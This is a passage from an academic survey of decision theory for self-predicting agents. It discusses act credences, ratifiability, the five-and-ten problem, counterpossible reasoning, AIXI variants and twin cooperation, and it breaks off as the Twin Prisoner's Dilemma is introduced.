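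The reduced theory gives weaker guarantees, however. No axiom now connects the agent's beliefs supposing an act with its beliefs about the actual world. Values under different acts may also no longer share a common scale. In the earlier example, where one act pays $1 to $2 and another pays $10 to $20, only the trivial supposition linked the two ranges. Without it, the agent still prefers the second act, but the axioms don't determine how a difference in value under one act compares with a difference under the other. Letting the agent suppose "I perform one act or the other" could restore the link, but the agent has to know how likely each act is to value that supposition.

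A compromise would be to keep ordinary credences about states and drop only those about acts. Newcomb's problem shows why this is hard. Let q be the program's credence that the million is in the box and a its credence that it will take one box. Given a predictor who is right 99% of the time whichever act the program performs,

q = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a), so a = (q − 0.01)/0.98

A program with q = 0.5 is therefore committed to a = 0.5, and one with q = 0.794 to a = 0.8. Anyone who knows the predictor's accuracy and has a credence about the box also has a credence about the act. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) uses a similar argument against both Jeffrey's theory and CDT, insofar as the two conflict. He accepts only theories that evaluate acts by the conditional probabilities of their consequences and need no unconditional probabilities for acts. He also infers that choosing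 a plan for a series of decisions is not equivalent to making the decisions one at a time.

### The betting argument

Wolfgang Spohn argued against act credences in 1977, and Levi did the same in 1989 under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi's weaker thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility. His stronger thesis, which he defends by considering bets on what the agent will do, is that the agent should not assign probabilities to its options at all.

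Suppose a program values act A at 10 and act B at 4, and we offer it a bet that pays 5 if it performs A. If the bet costs 4.90, taking it and performing A yields 10.10, compared with 10 for A alone. The same reasoning works for any price below 5, so the program should value the bet at the full 5. Ordinarily, only someone certain of winning would pay that much. If betting rates measure credences, the program must be certain that it will perform A. By the weak thesis, B is then not an option. The argument applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another, so principles of rational choice would never rule out anything the agent could do. Levi concludes that an agent should not have act credences that double as betting rates.

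A bet on B raises the same difficulty. If the bet pays 5, the program should refuse it at any price above zero, because B plus the prize is worth 9 and A is worth 10. If the bet pays 100, the program should be willing to pay up to 94 for it and then perform B. Raising the stake thus moves the betting rate for B from 0 to 0.94, although the program has learned nothing about itself. Liu and Price explain that a bet on one's own present act adds a prize to that act. Ramsey defined credences by dispositions to bet, so on his definition there is no act credence for the bet to reveal.

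Levi does not claim that act credences are incoherent. He allows that an agent could have them if it did not use them to calculate expected values, but like Spohn he thinks they would then be useless.

### Replies from Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) objects that an agent's willingness to take a bet together with an act does not show that it would take the bet on its own. If the agent doubts that it will perform A, it should hesitate to pay nearly 5 for a prize of 5. Levi answers that the agent in his example controls both the act and the bet, so it can have no such doubts once it chooses the combination.

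Levi seems right about the combination, but Rabinowicz makes a better point, which is that betting rates stop being a good measure of credence when the offer of a bet would change the probability of the event. The bet on B is an example, because a prize of 100 gives the program a reason to perform B. Joyce made the same point in a 2002 reply to Levi and concluded that act credences are hard to measure but not incoherent. Joyce's theorem also avoids the problem, since it starts from the agent's direct judgements of likelihood and does not infer act credences from bets.

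Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks an agent can assign probabilities to its acts and avoid this reasoning by leaving them out of the calculation of expected utility. On his account, an agent regards an act as under its control if it is certain that it will perform the act given that it decides to, and that it won't given that it decides otherwise. Joyce argues that such an agent needs credences about its decisions to explain how it comes to act, and that an agent with these credences must also have credences about its acts. Liu and Price reply that the certainties about control do not by themselves require unconditional credences, because an agent can take conditional probabilities as basic.

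In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek emphasises the problems caused by gaps in an agent's credences. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about where he will go, he can have none about whether she will worry. In another example, someone studies an unidentified agent's situation, forms credences about what that agent will choose, and then discovers that she is the agent. Hájek finds it odd that her credences should suddenly vanish. A program could be in the same position if it analysed a piece of code and then learned that the code was its own.

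Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, respond that such gaps are common in any reasoner who needs time to think. Their detective, Marple, is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon working out what it means. Reporting her credence as 75% during the afternoon would be misleading, and no other figure is available yet. The comparison makes temporary gaps look less alarming, but it leaves out that a deliberating agent settles what it will do by deciding, while Marple's opinion will be settled by evidence.

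### Is the dispute about words?

Liu and Price think this difference explains what is right in Levi's thesis. They draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's discussion of transparency. A person who is asked whether she believes it is raining looks at the weather, not at her own mind. Similarly, if she is asked what she is about to do, she considers what would be best to do. She could also predict her behaviour from evidence, as an observer would, but while she is deciding she answers the question by making up her mind.

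They argue that the disagreement between Levi and Joyce about this is mostly over terminology. Ramsey and Levi reserve "belief" for states that respond to evidence, so they don't count an intention as a belief. Joyce thinks an intention partly consists of a belief about what one will do. But he holds that a deliberating agent may ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do, a principle he calls evidential autonomy. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws a similar distinction, describing a decision as a view of one's future based on reasons for acting rather than evidence of what is likely. In its example, neuroscientists control a volunteer through a brain chip and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, so she can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

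Everyone in the debate limits the restriction to acts the agent is deciding on now. Ramsey allowed people to predict their own future choices, and Joyce says that evidential autonomy does not extend to acts that will result from later deliberation. So even on Levi's view, the program that is deciding tonight whether to install new code for tomorrow's Newcomb problem may assign probabilities to what each procedure would do tomorrow. The dispute is over its credence about whether it will install the code tonight.

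Liu and Price also show that whether an agent has act credences while it chooses depends on what we count as the agent. They imagine a machine that decides by tossing an internal coin and can estimate the result during the toss. Another machine has no coin and tosses its own processor, so it cannot think during the toss. Only the first has act credences while it chooses. A person and a phone that predicts her choices could likewise count together as a larger agent with act credences, although Liu and Price prefer to exclude the phone because it takes no responsibility for her decision. Their diagnosis explains much of the disagreement between Levi and Joyce, but act credences still matter, because in some problems they affect which act CDT recommends.

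### Self-fulfilling beliefs

In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that an agent's beliefs about its immediately available acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that the agent can create new evidence about what it will do. This evidence can outweigh any earlier correlation between its acts and the state of the world. Joyce builds on David Velleman's idea that we are free to adopt a belief if we know adopting it will make it true.

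In Joyce's account, an agent becomes more confident that it will decide on an act as the act comes to look better than its alternatives. Deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain of one decision. The agent's belief that it will decide on the act helps bring about that decision, so each rise in confidence produces the evidence that justifies it. Without this effect, the growing confidence would be wishful thinking.

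Liu and Price point out that this does not explain why the agent may ignore its earlier evidence. They give the example of a coin with a sentence on each face stating that the coin landed with that face up. The sentence that lands face up is always true, but we can still have good evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. They think transparency explains why the agent may ignore such evidence, since an agent that is deciding has stopped treating its act as something to predict.

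Beliefs about one's own acts can also be self-defeating. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who does the opposite of whatever a prediction machine tells him he will do. In a second version, Bob makes the predictions himself, so no confident prediction he makes about his acts can come true.

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which Abram Demski presents and credits largely to Scott Garrabrant, covers both kinds of belief. The agent has a function f, where f(p) is the probability an event would have if the agent's credence in it were p. A credence p is acceptable only if f(p) = p, which means that holding it does not make it wrong. The agent adopts the acceptable credence with the highest expected utility. Demski requires f to be continuous, which ensures that a fixed point exists. For example, if Bob's behaviour changes smoothly as his confidence changes, he has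 a fixed point between 0 and 1.

FixDT does not need a list of acts. Suppose a robot's motor switches on with probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, where p is the robot's credence that it will switch on. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the robot can turn the motor on by becoming certain that it will turn on. A credence of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.648, and further adjustments move the credence towards 1, while a credence of 0.4 gives 0.352 and then moves towards 0. The fixed point at 0.5 therefore repels nearby credences, and Demski doubts that an agent could learn of such points from experience. An agent may also fail to learn of an attracting fixed point. If a false hypothesis leads it to settle at a bad fixed point, the true hypothesis may make the same predictions there, so the agent's observations will not favour the true hypothesis.

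Joyce's theory and FixDT both rely on self-fulfilling beliefs, but they can lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a program one-boxes with a probability equal to its credence p that it will, and a predictor who can read p puts the million in the box with the same probability. Every p is then a fixed point, and the program's expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). FixDT selects p = 1, so the program takes one box. Joyce's causal agent moves towards two-boxing because at every stage, given its current beliefs about the box, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

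### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, changing the agent's credences about its own acts changes the causal values of both acts by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The order can change in Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. An agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and it will die if it is in the same city as Death tomorrow. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the agent will be. Suppose the prediction has a 99% chance of being right whichever city the agent chooses, and survival is worth 10 and death 0.

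Let p be the agent's credence that it will go to Aleppo. Its credence that Death will be there is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), or 0.01 + 0.98p. Since neither act affects where Death goes, CDT uses this figure for both:

V(Aleppo) = 10 × (1 − 0.01 − 0.98p) = 9.9 − 9.8p

V(Damascus) = 10 × (0.01 + 0.98p) = 0.1 + 9.8p

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Causal value of Aleppo | Causal value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
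| 0.2 | 7.94 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.06 | 7.94 |

CDT assigns a higher value to whichever city the agent thinks it is less likely to choose. EDT assigns both cities a value of 0.1 however likely the agent thinks it is to choose each one, because going to either city is strong evidence that Death is there.

These numbers conflict with Joyce's 2002 statement that act credences play no role in evaluating acts. The act credence affects V through the agent's credence about Death, even though it does not appear in the formula for V. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, accepts this point and says that evidence about what one is likely to do is relevant whenever it bears on what one's acts would cause.

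### Ratifiability and deliberational dynamics

An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility supposing the agent has irrevocably decided to perform it. Skyrms (1990) gives the calculation, which evaluates every act using the probabilities of the states given a single proposition, in this case the decision. If the agent decides on Aleppo, Death is 99% likely to be there, so Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 9.9. Deciding on Damascus reverses the figures, so neither act is ratifiable.

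In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whichever act the program decides on, so two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not.

Joyce denies that CDT requires an agent in Damascus to act on its first calculation. In his view, CDT specifies how the agent should evaluate its acts at each moment, but the agent should act on those values only if they take account of all its available evidence about what its acts would cause and are compatible with its being confident that it will maximise expected utility. The values of an agent with p = 0.2 fail the second condition. The agent ranks Aleppo first, so if it expects to act rationally, it should think that it will probably go there. Once it thinks so, it no longer ranks Aleppo first.

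Joyce uses Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation to describe what happens next. The agent calculates the average value of its acts, weighted by its act credences, and raises its credence in acts that beat this average. One version of the rule is

new P(A) = P(A) × V(A) / (average value)

If the agent starts at p = 0.8, the average is 0.8 × 2.06 + 0.2 × 7.94 = 3.236. Its new credence in Aleppo is 0.8 × 2.06/3.236, or about 0.509. The credence is about 0.5002 after another step and settles at 0.5, where both cities have the same value. In Newcomb's problem, the same rule gradually makes the program almost certain that it will take both boxes. As it does, the program's estimate of what two-boxing is worth falls from $501,000 to about $11,000, if it keeps its conditional beliefs about the predictor fixed.

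The result can depend on which beliefs the agent holds fixed while its act credences change. Joyce illustrates this with Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem. The agent can shoot a tyrant or refrain. Shooting is worth 10 if it kills him and −10 if it misses, and refraining is worth 0. A brain lesion makes people miss, but it also gives many of them the nerve to shoot. About 30% of people have the lesion, and 70% of them shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Shooting initially has a causal value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Given that the agent shoots, however, the chance that it has the lesion is 0.21/0.28 = 75%, and shooting is worth −5.

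Deliberation stops when the agent thinks it is 50% likely to have the lesion, since shooting and refraining are then both worth 0. If the agent keeps fixed how strongly each act indicates the lesion, it ends with a 60% credence that it will shoot. If it instead keeps fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, that credence is 40%. Joyce prefers the second method, which treats the act as partly an effect of the lesion, but says he has no principled argument against the first.

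Joyce allows the agent to perform either act once it reaches equilibrium. The agent can be confident of acting rationally only because neither act would be irrational. This comes close to the empty theory of choice that Levi wanted to avoid, at least in problems of this kind. Joyce accepts this and says that decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions. But a program still has to produce an output. If it broke ties alphabetically, it would always go to Aleppo, and a predictor who knew the rule would send Death there.

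### What reinforcement learners converge to

Ratifiability also constrains programs that learn by trial and error and need not have any beliefs about their acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies decision processes in which rewards and changes of state can depend on the learner's policy as well as its act. The policy may be random, so a predictor can know that a learner goes to Aleppo half the time without knowing where it will go today.

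Their theorem covers value-based learners, which estimate the future reward of each act in each situation and use the estimates to choose. It makes two assumptions:

- In the limit, the learner almost always picks acts that its estimates rank highest.
- If its policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy.

Under these assumptions, if the policy converges, its limit is ratifiable in every situation the learner visits infinitely often. A policy is ratifiable in a situation if every act it sometimes performs there is among the best available, given that the learner follows the policy. If the limit were not ratifiable, the learner would discover that another act brought more reward and would change its behaviour. Bell and colleagues show that standard algorithms such as Q-learning satisfy the accuracy assumption if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy,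 the learner keeps trying every act, and its learning rates are suitable.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that always one-boxes gets 10, and one that always two-boxes gets 5. But under any policy, switching to two-boxing on a single occasion adds 5. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, so a learner that meets the theorem's assumptions cannot converge to the better policy. This result depends on what the predictor responds to. If it predicts each individual act with fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary decision process, and a learner could find that one-boxing earns more on average.

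A ratifiable policy always exists in the continuous setting, but a learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An "epsilon-greedy" learner, which usually picks the act with the highest estimated value but occasionally picks at random, cannot converge to an even split. Bell and colleagues also tested learners that choose higher-valued acts more often and become less random over time. They changed the problem so that meeting Death in Aleppo was worth 5 instead of 0. If the policy chooses Aleppo with probability x, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5x and Damascus 10x, so the ratifiable policy has x = 2/3. The learners reliably reached it when their randomness decreased slowly enough.

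Slow cooling does not always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. Near that policy, learning pushes the probabilities further from it, much as the robot's credences move away from 0.5. They proved that a broad class of learners that keep exploring will almost surely never settle on any policy in this problem.

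## What can a program believe about an act it is certain not to perform?

A deterministic program's act follows from its code and its input. Bayesian theories usually assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth. A logically omniscient program that knows its own code and input therefore knows what it will do, as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* points out. It gives one act a probability of one and all the others zero. Levi would object that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own acts, but this program can't avoid doing so, because the probabilities follow from facts about its code.

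To choose well, the program still has to compare its acts, so it needs beliefs about what would happen if it performed an act it is certain it won't perform.

### Joyce's conditions at zero and one

For any act A, Joyce's conditions place P(X‖A) between P(X & A) and P(X & A) + 1 − P(A). If P(A) = 1, both limits equal P(X), so supposing A changes nothing. Axiom 1 extends this to preferences. Joyce reasons that supposing a proposition makes it certain while changing the agent's other opinions as little as possible, and that no change is needed if the proposition is already certain.

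If P(A) = 0, the limits on probabilities supposing A are 0 and 1. The agent's beliefs supposing A must still obey the laws of probability and make A certain, but they need not preserve any of its unconditional beliefs. Suppose a program is certain to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and thinks the predictor is 99% reliable. It gives the million a probability of 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 11,000. Joyce's conditions let it give the million any probability supposing one-boxing. One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing if that probability is above 0.011 and less if it is below.

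Certainty about an act can also break the chain of overlapping values that Axiom 6 requires. In the earlier example, only the agent's ordinary preferences linked an act that pays $1 to $2 with one that pays $10 to $20. If the agent is certain to perform the first act, those preferences cover only $1 to $2 and no longer link the two acts, so the chain is broken unless some other supposition links them.

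CDT settles more than the bare conditions do. It keeps the probability of the million at 0.01 whichever act the program supposes, so one-boxing is worth 10,000 and two-boxing 11,000. Imaging needs no division by P(A) either, since it moves probability to the nearest worlds where A is true. But for a program, it is unclear which worlds are nearest. The same code, given the same input on working hardware, produces the same act in every possible world. A world where the program acts differently must therefore change at least one of the three, and the program's expectations depend on which.

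Joyce doesn't discuss programs, but his conditions restrict how a program can describe its acts. A program might describe one-boxing as the mathematical claim that its code, run on its input, outputs "one box". If the code does not output this, the claim is a contradiction. The program then cannot suppose the claim, because Joyce's second condition gives any supposed proposition a probability of one, while every probability function gives a contradiction a probability of zero. The program has to describe the act as a physical event instead, such as a robot arm lifting one box. That event is logically possible even if the program is certain that it won't happen.

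### Joyce's remedy for Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey's theory fails more visibly, because it uses ordinary conditional probabilities. If P(A) = 0, then P(X|A) = P(X & A)/P(A) is 0/0, and A has no desirability unless we assign one by convention. An act that the agent is certain to perform has the same desirability as a tautology, so once the agent has made up its mind to do what it most prefers, it seems to become indifferent to doing it.

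Jeffrey replied that we should distinguish the agent's desirabilities before and after it makes up its mind. The agent can then regard itself as better off for having decided on A. Joyce accepts this but thinks it leaves out comparisons among the rejected acts. An agent might justify A by saying that A is better than B and B is better than C. In Jeffrey's theory, once the agent has settled on A, it can say that A is better than B but not that B is better than C.

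Joyce's remedy is to replace ordinary conditional probability with a Rényi–Popper measure, which takes conditional probabilities as basic. They obey a product rule:

P(X & Y|Z) = P(X|Y & Z) × P(Y|Z)

Suppose a computer draws a number at random between 0 and 1. The probability that it draws exactly 0.3 is zero, as is the probability of exactly 0.7. We can still judge that, given that it drew one of these numbers, the two are equally likely. Similarly, an agent that has irrevocably decided to take both boxes can judge that one-boxing would be better news.

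The product rule allows this judgement but does not determine it. If Z is a trivial truth and Y has a probability above zero, the rule fixes P(X|Y) as the usual ratio. If Y has probability zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever P(X|Y) is. Two programs that are certain to take both boxes could therefore assign the million different probabilities given one-boxing, such as 0.99 and 0.01. They would then value one-boxing at 990,000 and 10,000 respectively. Joyce also warns that Rényi–Popper measures are unsuited to beliefs about what would happen if the agent acted differently. They give an act's value as news, which can differ from its causal value.

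### The five-and-ten problem

A program designed to get as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The five-and-ten problem is that some reasonable-looking programs take the $5. In MIRI's example, the program has access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever bill the program takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

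We would expect the search to fail, but Löb's theorem implies that a long enough search succeeds. Write □P for "P is provable". Then the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if a theory can prove that P is true if provable, it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement "If the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0." The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program finds it, and takes the $5 because 5 is more than 0.
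2. The program gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The program does not take the $10. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the two pieces of code, so the program's theory can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory can prove P.
6. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

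MIRI calls the proof of "If the program takes $10 it gets $0" spurious, although it contains no logical mistake. The statement is true because the program does not take the $10. More thinking doesn't help, since the program's conclusion is already correct.

Joyce's conditions rule out part of this reasoning. In standard logic, a false claim implies everything, so the theory can also prove that the program would get a million dollars by taking the $10. Under a supposition, probabilities must add up to one, so the program can't be certain of getting both nothing and a million. But it can be certain of getting nothing if its algebra includes a state in which taking the $10 pays $0. A program that is certain to take the $5 may give that state a probability of one on the supposition that it takes the $10. It then values taking the $5 at 5 and taking the $10 at 0, so it maximises expected utility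 by taking the $5.

A causal agent avoids the mistake if it already believes that taking the $10 bill would pay $10, and holds this belief fixed. We know that taking the bill would pay $10 because we set up the problem as a function from acts to payouts. MIRI points out that a program inside the problem can't observe that function, only what actually happens.

The order in which a program searches for proofs also affects its choice. A program that looks for any proofs about what each act pays, starting with the shortest, takes the $10, because the correct payouts are easy to prove. But if the world's code is rewritten to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the shortest proof may again be spurious.

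### Keeping every act possible

One response is to stop the program from becoming certain of its act. MIRI suggests a rule that makes the program switch to another act whenever it becomes too confident of what it will do. In a strict version, the program first looks for a proof that it won't take a particular bill, and takes that bill if it finds one.

In the five-and-ten problem, this rule eliminates the spurious proof that if the program takes the $10, it gets $0. The theory can easily prove that taking the $10 pays $10, so with the spurious proof it could also prove that the program does not take the $10. If the first search is long enough to find a proof of this, the program takes the $10, and the theory has proved something false. A sound theory can't do this, so it contains no spurious proof short enough for the program to find.

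A drawback of the rule is that it works by limiting what the program can know about itself. A logically omniscient program couldn't follow it, because it would be certain which act it was going to perform, and the rule would make it perform a different one. The rule is also dangerous if the theory is unsound, because a mistaken proof that the program will not do something disastrous would make the program do it.

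Random exploration makes the program try every act now and then. A program that takes the $5 one time in a hundred loses five cents a game on average, but it learns what taking each bill yields. The program must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from unpredictable exploration. MIRI imagines an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. If the agent steals only when it happens to explore, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may see no point in punishing a rare anomaly. The agent then learns that stealing is worthwhile. But if it made stealing its normal policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

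Doubt about the hardware gives every act a positive probability without the agent having to give anything up, but it can produce equally bad beliefs. MIRI describes an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and damaged circuits subtract 100. If the agent goes right, its circuits are damaged, so an evidential agent values going right at −90. It goes left every time and never finds out that it is wrong. A causal agent treats the state of its circuits as unaffected by its choice and values going right at almost 10.

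The program could also give up logical omniscience. Before it has finished computing its decision, it might give "my code outputs $10" a probability of 0.6, just as a person might be unsure of the millionth digit of pi. It could then condition on either act. MIRI's view is that a logically omniscient agent cannot avoid the problem, and that a realistic agent without omniscience may still face it, because it may come to know what it will do. Giving up omniscience also makes Joyce's theorem harder to apply. We would have to add logically impossible worlds to the algebra, such as one where the code outputs $10 although it actually outputs $5, and the axioms don't specify what else is true in such a world.

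### Formalising logically impossible acts

A "counterpossible" is a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, many computer scientists believe, without proof, that P ≠ NP, which roughly means some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. We can reason that internet encryption would fail if P = NP, and this would still seem right even if someone proved that P ≠ NP.

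Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, look for a similar way to reason about a program's acts. They start from the causal graphs that many versions of CDT use, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To suppose an act, the agent cuts the arrows leading into the act's node and sets the node to the chosen value. This requires a graph with a single node for the act, which may be hard to draw if the program runs on several machines at once.

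Their first attempt adds a node for the output of the program's algorithm, with arrows to everything that depends on it. The agent supposes that the algorithm has a different output and works out the consequences. To build such a graph, the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when the code is disguised or written in a different programming language. It would also need to know how changing one mathematical fact affects others, and nobody has a general account of that.

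The second attempt drops the graph. The program lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it checks each act for a proof of "if I perform this act, I get this outcome", and it performs the first act for which it finds one. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with getting $10. If it could prove that taking the $5 yields $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so its theory would have proved something false. It can prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10.

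This procedure succeeds where MIRI's program fails because it looks for the best outcome first. Soares and Fallenstein show that this works more generally when the procedure evaluates itself. If the theory could prove that the program won't perform some act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. The program would then perform either that act, contradicting the proof, or another act that it had proved leads to the best outcome. So either the program gets the best outcome, or the theory can't rule out any act and the program's proofs are genuine.

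The procedure can go wrong when it evaluates other programs. Suppose a program always chooses Low, and High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The theory can prove that the program doesn't choose Medium, so it can also prove that choosing Medium would yield 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium. The procedure also requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general, and it can't weigh outcomes that depend on chance. Soares and Fallenstein say that a version using expected utility would have to condition on an output with probability zero, so the original problem returns.

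### Evidential and causal choice over time

Another approach is to build uncertainty about the agent's acts into its model. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers an agent that alternates between acting and receiving observations and rewards. A hidden state can influence its acts as well as its observations and rewards. The paper requires the agent's model to give every act a positive probability in every hidden state, because otherwise the agent could not condition on the act and so could not deliberate about it.

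The model must give every act some probability in every hidden state, which makes it inaccurate, since the agent actually follows a deterministic policy. The requirement also excludes perfect predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the box is full, so the model must leave some chance that the agent two-boxes when the box is full.

Everitt and colleagues find two ways to extend EDT to a series of choices. An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent also treats its planned responses to future percepts as evidence. CDT has only one extension, because intervening on later acts provides no further evidence.

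A medical problem shows the difference. A parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, since petting it is a sign of infection. The policy-evidential agent takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent has not yet met a kitten, so it goes to the doctor.

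| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One-box | One-box | Two-box |
| Newcomb, with a contract that penalises two-boxing | Don't sign, one-box | Don't sign, one-box | Sign before the prediction, one-box |
| Newcomb, with a chance to look in the box | Don't look, one-box | Don't look, one-box | Indifferent about looking, two-box |
| Kitten | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
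| Kitten, with a doctor | See doctor, don't pet | Skip doctor, don't pet | See doctor, pet |

The contract costs $300,000 and requires the agent to pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility an agent using it ends up with. By that test, CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem and EDT does badly in the kitten case, so they conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

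The causal results also depend on how we set up the model. If we merge all the hidden states into one and treat the uncertainty about them as chance, the probabilities of acts and percepts stay the same, and so do the evidential agents' choices. But the causal agent then makes the same choices as the action-evidential agent. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

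### Agents outside their own hypotheses

Giving every act a positive probability doesn't ensure that the agent's beliefs about each act are accurate. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, shows why. Its prior is a mixture of every environment in a very broad class that includes all computable ones, with more weight on simpler environments. It learns from its percepts and plans to maximise its reward. It treats itself as separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game.

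*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that uses a single mixture to predict both its acts and its percepts. Because the mixture gives every finite sequence a positive probability, joint AIXI can condition on any act. When it does, it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the act, so it is a kind of evidential agent. But its own decisions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe, so none of them correctly describes its behaviour.

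Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a very simple environment. In their example, every act is 0 or 1, and the reward always equals the act. For some infinite sequences of acts, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to all the rewards so far falls towards zero, whereas the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns would stay above a fixed positive number. However, the proof lets an adversary choose the acts, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

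The trouble arises partly because the mixture reserves some probability for the sequence ending. If we rescale its predictions to add up to one, they become accurate in every deterministic environment it includes, even when an adversary chooses the acts. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

Reflective oracles offer a more general solution. A reflective oracle answers whether a program will produce a given output with a probability above some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle answers at random. This avoids a contradiction when a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above one half and then does the opposite. The oracle answers "yes" half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time.

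A version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Some reflective oracles can be approximated by a computation that keeps revising its answers and eventually settles on the right ones. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how the agent would handle self-improvement.

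### The grain of uncertainty

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a broader theory of agents that predict their own acts. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes both the agent and its environment. The agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in whenever it acts or receives a percept. When it plans, it sets aside its prediction of what it will do, considers possible policies, and estimates each act's consequences by conditioning on that act.

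For this to work, every act must have a positive probability after every possible history. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty. It is easy to satisfy, since including one universe where everything happens at random is enough.

This guarantees little, as we can see from repeated rounds of the five-and-ten problem with invented numbers. Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.999 to a universe in which it always takes the $5 bill and gets $5, and 0.001 to a universe in which it picks a bill at random and gets $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability. Taking the $10 would rule out the first universe, so the program expects an average of $4 from doing so. It expects almost $5 from taking the $5, so it takes the $5 every time.

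The program's main hypothesis is then true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent gives the true universe a positive probability, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions of what will actually happen become accurate. The program meets this condition and predicts its future almost perfectly, but it never learns what taking the $10 bill would pay. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same difficulty for ordinary Bayesian agents in general environments. An agent that expects disaster if it ever departs from its policy will never gather the evidence that would correct that expectation.

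A wider range of hypotheses can help. Suppose we add a universe in which the program picks a bill at random and each bill pays its face value. Each time the program takes the $5 and gets $5, the odds of this universe over the one with random payouts quadruple. The program soon expects more than $5 from taking the $10, and switches. Meulemans and colleagues use a very wide range of universes and favour simple ones, which makes this correction more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

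### Cooperation between twins

Meulemans and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to predict the effects of an act. It can condition on the act, which may change its beliefs about which universe it is in, or it can intervene, which means updating those beliefs on its percepts but not on its acts. They choose conditioning because it gives agents new ways to reach cooperation, and because current AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

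The choice matters in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

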